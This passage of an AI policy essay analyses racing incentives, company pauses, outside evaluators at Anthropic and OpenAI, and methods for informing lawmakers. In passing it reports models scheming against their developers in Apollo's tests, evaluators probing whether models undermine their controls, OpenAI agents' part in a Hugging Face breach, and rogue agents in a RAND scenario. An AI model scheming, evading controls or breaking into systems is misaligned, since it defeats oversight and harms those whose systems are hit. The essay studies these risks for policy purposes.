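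Suppose two companies agree about the risks, and each chooses whether to slow down or race. They share a market worth 100. Each earns 50 if they make the same choice, but if only one slows, it earns 20 and its rival earns 80. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both slow, 20% if only one does and 30% if neither does. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Its payoff is its earnings minus the expected loss, so if both race, each gets 50 − 30 = 20.

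| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Companies A and B both prefer slowing together (a payoff of 40 each) to racing together (20 each). But each company is 20 better off racing than slowing, whatever the other does. So both race, even though both chief executives think this carries a 30% chance of catastrophe.

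The result depends on how bad companies think a catastrophe would be. A company that slows down alone loses 30 in earnings and reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, so slowing down is worth it if the company counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 300. An executive who expects to die in the catastrophe should presumably count it as a far larger loss.

An executive may still race if he thinks slowing alone would hardly reduce the risk because a rival will build the same system a few months later. If slowing reduces the risk by only 1 point, the loss has to exceed 3,000 to justify it, and if slowing does not reduce the risk at all, no loss is large enough. His decision can therefore depend more on how much he thinks his company's restraint would help than on how dangerous he thinks AI is. Amodei makes an argument of this kind when he writes that not building the technology may leave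 it to authoritarian powers. The belief that restraint would not help is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, so it deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

In the example, a penalty of more than 20 for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the other company did. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to arrange a joint pause:

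- each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure
- developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions
- developers hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails its tests
- the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

A legal requirement would be the easiest to back with a penalty. An agreement between developers might also break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

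OpenAI paused some of its training alone, which the table might seem to rule out. But a company loses little market share by pausing for two weeks, and much of the harm from a second break-in would have fallen on OpenAI itself. The table is a better guide to whether a company will pause for a year.

### Why the companies changed their rules

New information best explains the timing of OpenAI's decisions in the summer, because the company changed its research controls straight after discovering the breach. But the whole industry was watching, so concern for its reputation would have led it to do the same. The Astra warning is easier to interpret because it followed test results that the public didn't know about, although announcing that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises the model.

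Competition better explains Anthropic's decision in February. If Anthropic had only learned that its thresholds were vague, it could have written clearer ones and kept the pledge. Instead, it separated its own promises from those it would like the whole industry to make, which makes sense if it feared having to pause while other developers carried on.

Decisions caused by staff pressure are harder to find. The July letter eventually had 1,224 signatures, but it asked the US government to act, and OpenAI had already restricted its research by then. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option of one later. Employees may have more influence in private, since a company that loses its researchers can't train models.

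Legal risk has grown since the summer. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI announced its outside assessors at about the same time, but it had promised them in September, so the lawsuit did not prompt the decision to use them. The possibility of a lawsuit may still have made the company more careful throughout.

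### Promises since September

Anthropic committed itself to only one of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, which was to admit outside evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company is slowing down, but admitting them does not slow it down. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that this did not mean halting training. He gave no maximum speed, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken its word.

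METR's researchers were already examining Anthropic when the essay came out, and their November report estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. As in the payoff table, an executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still run a company that is speeding up.

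Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators fairly quickly. On 15 October, about five weeks after the essay, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

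Redactions can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR and Anthropic arranged before the new terms, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what was driving the acceleration would have shown rivals how to go faster. His point is fair, but the redactions mean that legislators have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

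By contrast, Anthropic held a veto over an earlier review but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, and evaluators who see more confidential information will probably have to leave more out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations. Their work is narrower than that phrase suggests:

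- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring.
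- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, said in the same article that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" his promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

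Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which is more than the public knew about most of the summer's pauses.

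Developers also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that no one who does other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which turned it down.

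The White House accord of 29 September brought in more companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what the assessors see. It may also have made it easier for OpenAI to defend a weaker programme than Altman had promised. OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's promise.

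Anthropic and OpenAI promised to use outside evaluators more than two weeks before they signed the accord, so their programmes can't be credited to it. A better test of the accord is whether the other four companies let in evaluators who are free to publish unfavourable findings.

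## Methods for improving decision-makers' understanding

Even if outside evaluators publish everything they find at Anthropic and OpenAI, someone in government has to read the reports, understand them and know what to ask next. Advocates, think tanks, universities and parliaments have tried various ways to help officials do this. Most address the first two ways an update can fail, when evidence doesn't reach decision-makers or reaches them but doesn't change what they believe.

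### Briefings and demonstrations

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes in unusual detail how ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, briefs lawmakers. García Martínez and a colleague begin their 45-minute meetings with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She expects listeners to ask for proof if she simply asserts the risk herself, but when she hands them the list of signatories, they want to know why these people are worried.

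She then explains that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and so do not fully understand how they work. She demonstrates this with Apollo Research's tests in which models schemed against their developers. Apollo has summarised these tests in a two-minute video. She compares AI with bridges and medicines, whose makers have to prove them safe before anyone uses them. Finally, she asks the lawmaker to sign a public statement that repeats the extinction warning and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

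The conversations reveal assumptions that a written report would miss. One parliamentarian said that if an AI system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it. A staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff.

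Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver and found similar gaps in knowledge in Washington. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of the House did not know that people can't readily interpret how a large language model works. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. A briefer can fill gaps like these in a few minutes without having to persuade anyone that AI might cause human extinction.

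By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed ControlAI's statement. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that the statement had 125 signatories a year later, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They also report that 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, which suggests that at most about 80 people signed this way. The other 45 or so presumably signed without a briefing or before theirs started.

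lgonza and the co-author also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. With about three full-time advisers working on lawmakers, ControlAI gained roughly 94 signatories a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in about a year, and the climate campaign Zero Hour has averaged about 45 parliamentarians a year. The two writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. They concede in the same article's list of caveats that signatures are not policy, and that some signatories might have reached the same view unaided.

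This comparison shows how fast ControlAI recruits. Measuring whether its briefings improve understanding would require giving the same test to lawmakers who had received one and similar lawmakers who had not. Later signatures are weaker evidence than early ones that a briefing convinced the signer. The first signatures took some courage, because MPs and staff had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Once 40 to 50 people had signed, García Martínez found the rest easier to recruit, partly because lawmakers saw trusted colleagues taking part.

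She wrote early in 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. But at the end of July, Fortune reported that "more than 125" lawmakers supported the campaign, about the same number as in May. Either recruitment had slowed or Fortune was using an old figure.

The experiments with American state legislators and Brazilian mayors provide better evidence that briefings can work. But those sessions presented research, whereas ControlAI's briefings are advocacy and can turn into lobbying. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, MPs proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

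A lawmaker with two assistants can't check most of what a well-prepared campaigner tells him, so he may adopt the campaigner's framework along with the facts. For instance, ControlAI holds that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, a claim many experts dispute. A long list of eminent signatories does not settle the dispute, because many of them rely on the same evidence and arguments.

García Martínez replies that technology companies already use every resource they have to influence lawmakers. She cites Mass_Driver's finding that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. In Britain, lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. García Martínez also thinks advocates should tell every party the same thing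 and admit what they don't know.

This is a good argument for letting ControlAI into Parliament, but it doesn't make the briefings balanced. The companies mostly meet ministers, while ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, so each group may hear mainly one side.

### In-house experts, fellowships and courses

For the same January debate, the House of Lords Library wrote its own briefing, which mentions AI's benefits as well as the risk of losing control of it. The library serves every member and does not ask them to sign a statement. Such expertise helps evidence reach lawmakers and can help them turn a position into a workable bill.

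The best-known attempt to give legislators technical advice was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972. Six Democrats and six Republicans, drawn equally from the two chambers, oversaw it. When a committee asked for a study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, then wrote a report that set out the options and their likely consequences without recommending one. The office published about 750 studies. A 1983 study found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Nobody knows how much the study contributed to the ban, and most of the evidence for the office's value consists of cases like this one.

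After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, they wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment cost just over $20 million a year. Critics complained that its reports came too late to be useful and duplicated other agencies' work. Some Republicans also remembered its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed in September 1995. The political scientist Bruce Bimber later argued that it had stayed fairly neutral because it served many committees and both parties, any of which could have turned against it. In his account, the office was unusually trustworthy but had few devoted defenders.

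Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so, but the final budget did not include the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expanded its own technology team instead.

A revived office would have to work faster than the old one. Advances in AI models might make an 18-month study outdated before it was published, as they may do to the EU's standards for high-risk systems. An office that answered members' questions within days might be more useful for AI than one that wrote long reports, though someone would still have to do the slower research that the answers depend on.

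Fellowships lend experts to the government. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow can read a developer's safety report, draft questions for a hearing and notice that a definition in a bill covers the wrong models.

Fellowships raise much the same objection as ControlAI's briefings. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, funded Horizon's fellows, and that critics thought this skewed the advice Congress received. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda. A fellow's influence is harder to see than that of a campaigner who visits for 45 minutes, because the fellow works as one of the staff for months. An office can reduce the problem by asking who pays the fellow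 and by hiring its own permanent experts.

Courses reach more people than fellowships but for less time. Stanford University, for example, has run a short AI boot camp for congressional staff since 2022. Organisers of fellowships and courses usually report how many people took part and what they thought of the programme, which doesn't show how much they learned. If 60 people apply for 30 places on a course, the organisers can measure learning by filling the places by lottery and giving all 60 the same test six months later.

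### Scientific assessments and guides to testing claims

The International AI Safety Report is meant to be harder for officials to dismiss than a company's report, which they may see as marketing, or a campaigner's, which they may see as alarmism. It originated at the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarise the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the safeguards work. Some 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated people to advise them. The report describes where experts disagree and does not recommend policies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

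The report has reached at least some of its intended readers. Peter Kyle, then the British minister responsible for AI, cited it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic (quoted in García Martínez). This is evidence that the report gave a minister an authoritative source, but he may already have held that view. Britain still had no bill on frontier AI 19 months after the conference.

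Assessments also go out of date. Before the first edition came out, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, and Bengio had to add a note about it at the front. The team has since published shorter updates between editions.

Guides teach officials to question evidence themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' two questions, about what would change a person's mind and when, are a very short guide. A longer one, *Twenty Tips for Interpreting Scientific Claims* (2013) by William Sutherland, David Spiegelhalter and Mark Burgman, explains to politicians why, for example, small samples mislead and control groups matter.

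Such a guide might help an official interpret Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's hacking test by prompting her to ask how many attempts a real attacker gets. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a nearly 60% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and other filters may catch some of them.

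There is good evidence that people can learn this kind of reasoning, though it comes from schoolchildren. Allen Nsangi and colleagues reported in 2017 on a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools. Children in half of the schools, chosen at random, had nine lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. Afterwards, 69% of them passed a test, compared with 27% in the other schools. A busy legislator who receives a leaflet may learn much less than children who had a term of lessons.

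### Forecasting panels

On a forecasting panel, people give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, and somebody scores them later. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

> Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose one official puts the chance that Congress will pass an AI safety law by a certain date at 80%, and another puts it at 55%. If the law passes by then, the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second 0.20. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.30. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

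Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p = q. Public statements carry no such incentive, so a panel can help to separate what officials believe from what is convenient for them to say. After enough questions, it can also show whether the legislator or her sceptical colleague has been using better likelihood ratios.

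Training can improve forecasts. During tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better over the following year. The volunteers were not current policymakers, but government forecasts can be scored too. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were accurate but too cautious.

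Scoring forecasts is of little use for the most serious risks. If one expert gives a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1%, and no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores differ by about 0.0001. Panels on AI therefore need many questions about smaller and nearer events, such as whether a government will restrict a model's release. Accurate forecasts of those events are only a modest reason to take someone's views on catastrophe more seriously, because a person can be good at predicting what regulators will do but bad at predicting what AI systems will do.

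### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, people act on events that have not happened. RAND, an American research organisation, runs one that takes two hours and needs no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

Between 10 and 16 people play the department heads who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, they learn that a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have occurred around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. After an expert answers their questions, the players discuss what the president should do.

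The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, for unknown reasons. The players must give new advice, and the facilitator then asks them to look back at what they recommended in the first turn, before they knew the cause. In some runs of RAND's exercises, players also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

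In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly and a response plan written in advance.

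The Hugging Face breach was far smaller than the imaginary attack in RAND's exercise, but it suggests the players had identified a real problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role a week after the intrusion ended. In a more serious attack, a government might have to spend that week guessing who or what was responsible.

RAND invited people from several departments and the intelligence agencies, but only 17 of the 50 participants in these runs were current or former officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one run had 11 analysts and one official. The work's funders include Open Philanthropy and other donors concerned about catastrophic AI risk, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

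Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe another RAND scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year while an American company claims to have built it already. Girven, writing for the RAND centre that runs the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now refers to hundreds of simulations.

*Intelligence Rising* is a long-running game about the development of advanced AI. Teams representing governments and AI companies decide each turn what to research and which policies to pursue, and a facilitator works out the consequences. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) presents the game as a way to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues,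 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. In these games, races to build AI were destabilising and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The roles listed for a session in Montréal include the US government, the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company, China, and the press and public (Luma, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*). The game starts in January 2028, when the company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee, and continues month by month. More than 200 people, including policymakers, had taken part in the project's exercises, according to a resource page from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

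### Judgement or the designers' assumptions?

Organisers have published little about whether these exercises change what players believe. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped to develop *Intelligence Rising*, says on its page about the game that it surveys players before and after they play and will publish the results shortly. The results do not appear to be public yet, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report only facilitators' impressions of how players' beliefs changed. RAND's notetakers record the issues, capabilities and plans that players discuss, which helps RAND to study the crisis but doesn't measure what players learned. The AI Futures Project's exercise has testimony from participants, such as the article *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*.

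World Climate is a similar game about climate change. Players negotiate as countries at a UN summit, and a computer model calculates how much the planet would warm under their pledges. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed 2,042 players in eight countries and reported in 2018 that the players knew more about climate change and felt more urgency about it after the game. The study had no control group, but the players were learning from a model that scientists had checked against the real climate.

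Nobody can check the rules of a game about AGI in that way, so a player who comes away expecting AGI sooner may only have learned the designers' assumptions. In *Intelligence Rising*, AI progress is deliberately faster than its designers expected. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, AI improves at the speed that *AI 2027* forecast.

The same applies to loss of control. RAND's designers put rogue agents into the second turn because they wanted to study the government's response, and could have done so whether the real chance of such an attack was 1% or 50%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the rogue agents' appearance in the story should not make a player think such an attack is more likely. Girven writes that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", but people find it hard to separate the two. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked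 people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win.

But players can learn some things that don't depend on the scenario being likely. An official who couldn't work out whom to blame for the attack has found a weakness in her government's plans that would also matter in an ordinary cyberattack. A player who assumed that an AI could never escape its developer's control may find that he can't identify an impossible step in the story. He then has good reason to reconsider, just as he would after hearing a sound argument.

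Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the outcomes of the game *Intelligence Rising* as validating fears that competition will lead companies to adopt unsafe technology. The players decide for themselves whether to race, so their decisions are some evidence of how people behave under pressure. But the rules and the facilitator largely determine whether racing leads to disaster in the game, so that outcome can't validate fears about the real world.

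An experiment could distinguish whether a crisis exercise improves officials' judgement or passes on its designers' assumptions. RAND could randomly assign officials to versions of Robot Insurgency in which the culprit is either a rogue AI or China, and later ask both groups how likely each kind of attack is in reality. If their answers differed, the designers' choice of culprit would have influenced their beliefs. To test judgement, RAND could present an unfamiliar crisis to both groups and to a third that had played neither version, and compare how often each group's members asked for evidence of who was responsible before recommending retaliation.

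Exercises can also prepare people for the wrong crisis, or reveal problems that nobody fixes. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which found that the country was not ready. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had not carried out many of the resulting recommendations. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, having planned mainly for influenza. It may help if the people who own the plans also run the exercise. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025, which CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes. (CIGI, a Canadian think tank, was the other host.)

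### Ranking the methods by evidence

The table lists the methods by strength of evidence, strongest first. Randomised comparisons rank highest, followed by before-and-after measurements and then testimony from organisers or participants.

| Method | Point of failure it mainly addresses | Strongest evidence on any subject | Strongest evidence on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short briefings | Evidence does not arrive | Randomised: US state legislators and Brazilian mayors | Before and after: the Harvard audience. For lawmakers, testimony and signatures |
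| Training in forecasting | Belief moves too little or too much | Randomised: volunteers in forecasting tournaments | Apparently none for policymakers |
| Guides to testing claims | Belief moves too little or too much | Randomised: Ugandan schoolchildren, after a term of lessons | Apparently none for policymakers |
| Scenario exercises | Belief does not move, or no plan exists | Before and after: players of World Climate | Testimony |
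| In-house experts, fellowships and courses | Evidence does not arrive, or nobody can write the rule | Mostly case histories and testimony | Mostly testimony |
| Scientific assessments | Officials distrust the source | Mostly citations and testimony | A minister's citation |

The email experiment was randomised and concerned AI, but it measured legislators' attention, so it does not change the ranking.

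A method near the bottom of the ranking may still be better than one near the top, because some methods are harder to test. Researchers can easily randomise who gets a 45-minute briefing, but they can hardly close a legislature's technology office at random to measure the effect. Weak evidence is harder to justify for scenario exercises. RAND has run hundreds of simulations with about 13 players each, so thousands of people have probably taken part. Asking each player for a few probability estimates before the first turn and after the last would take about five minutes.

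## Rules designed to be revised as evidence arrives

Briefings, courses and exercises work by changing people's minds, and they have to be repeated each time AI changes. Legislators can instead write revision into the rule by deciding in advance when officials must review it, who may amend it, or what event will make it stricter. The legislator whose bill had about a 17% chance of getting through Congress would then need to get it through only once.

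### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law on a set day unless legislators renew it. Legislative inaction, which normally keeps a law in force, therefore causes it to lapse.

An expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will look at the evidence. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and put an expiry date on 16 of its surveillance powers. When those powers came up for renewal in 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. Members may have concluded that the powers worked, or they may have feared being blamed if they ended one and another attack followed.

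Expiry can also end a rule that nearly everyone wants. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that set security standards for sites holding chemicals that terrorists could use. One senator objected to a quick vote, the Senate left for the summer, and the programme lapsed. A compulsory review is safer for a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, because the rule stays in force while officials examine it.

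The EU's AI Act relies on scheduled reviews, which the European Commission lists in *Article 112*, a page in its online guide to the Act. Every year the Commission must check whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. Wider reviews follow in 2028 and 2029 and then every four years, with an assessment of enforcement due by 2031.

The first annual check was the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May. Officials consulted national governments, collected 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mostly on news stories. The one potential gap they identified was that the Act did not ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people. They marked several other subjects for monitoring, including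 companion chatbots. Most governments that gave a view thought it was too early to change the lists, since enforcement had not begun.

The review had little influence on closing the one gap it found. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, EU negotiators had agreed on 7 May to ban "nudifier" apps, 13 days before the review came out. The newest incident in the data was by then almost a year old. Officials also set aside incidents that involved only hypothetical risks and concentrated on harm that had happened or had been reasonably likely to happen. This is a sensible way to check a list of banned products for gaps, but it is unlikely to help officials anticipate the first disaster of a new kind.

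### Letting a regulator change the numbers

A legislature can also let a regulator amend technical details without a new law. *Article 51* of the AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to amend the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from each country and then adopts the amendment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The amendment takes effect by default unless one of them objects. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such amendments at any time.

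A delegated amendment is not much faster than an ordinary law. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act took eight months as an ordinary law, while a delegated amendment takes three to six months plus the time the Commission needs to draft it. The bigger advantage is that a delegated amendment does not reopen the rest of the Act to lobbying.

But the Commission has to start the process, and although "shall" obliges it to act, it decides when an amendment is "necessary". In late July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵. A year earlier, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it and letting developers challenge the presumption. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026)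 listed the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The Act also leaves it unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains what the lawmakers intended, calls for adjustments as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a model could match an older 10²⁵ model with about 10²⁴ operations, so a threshold meant to cover that ability would have to fall to a ninth of its original level. But the largest models use more computing every year, so a threshold meant to cover only those models would have to rise. Officials need to decide what the threshold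 should measure before they can update it well.

If a compute threshold stays fixed, the number of models above it will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. If the threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator could handle that number, and nobody would have to amend the rule. However, a new model could fall outside the rules because somebody had trained a much bigger one, even if it was as dangerous as a model the rules covered the year before.

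A threshold of either kind depends on honest figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to check how much computing a developer used. Flexible rules also make it harder for companies to plan. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

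### If-then rules

Frontier developers' safety frameworks contain if-then rules, or conditional commitments, that pair a dangerous ability with the response it requires. A law can use the same design by fixing a condition, or trigger, in advance. When the condition is met, a rule must apply, tighten or come up for review.

If-then rules are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about how likely the condition is to be met. The legislator's sceptical colleague thinks AI agents that break rules are merely faulty software. He should still be willing to vote for strict controls on any model that shows dangerous abilities in a demanding test, because he expects few models to do so and the controls to impose little burden. If many do, the controls will apply to them even if he hasn't changed his mind.

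An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that if-then rules focus attention on the model, although harm often comes from how people and organisations use it. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can become less effective in very long conversations that the developers did not anticipate. The essay compares this focus with the response to Hurricane Katrina. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, though weak public services had also contributed to the deaths. The objection is a good reason to have other rules as well, but it is less persuasive against triggers for abilities such as breaking into well-protected computers, because the Hugging Face breach showed that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

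Somebody must also decide whether the trigger has been met, and a vague trigger can produce a dispute like the one between Anthropic and METR over how much AI had accelerated research. Whoever writes the trigger may be able to remove it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

### What a positive test means

Even a precisely defined trigger can flag the wrong models. Suppose 5% of new models have a dangerous capability, and a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 of the 50 that have the capability and 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, would have the capability.

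Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. The starting odds are 1 to 19, so the odds after a positive result are 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. A positive result therefore raises the probability about sixfold, but a rule that banned every flagged model would ban more than two harmless models for each dangerous one.

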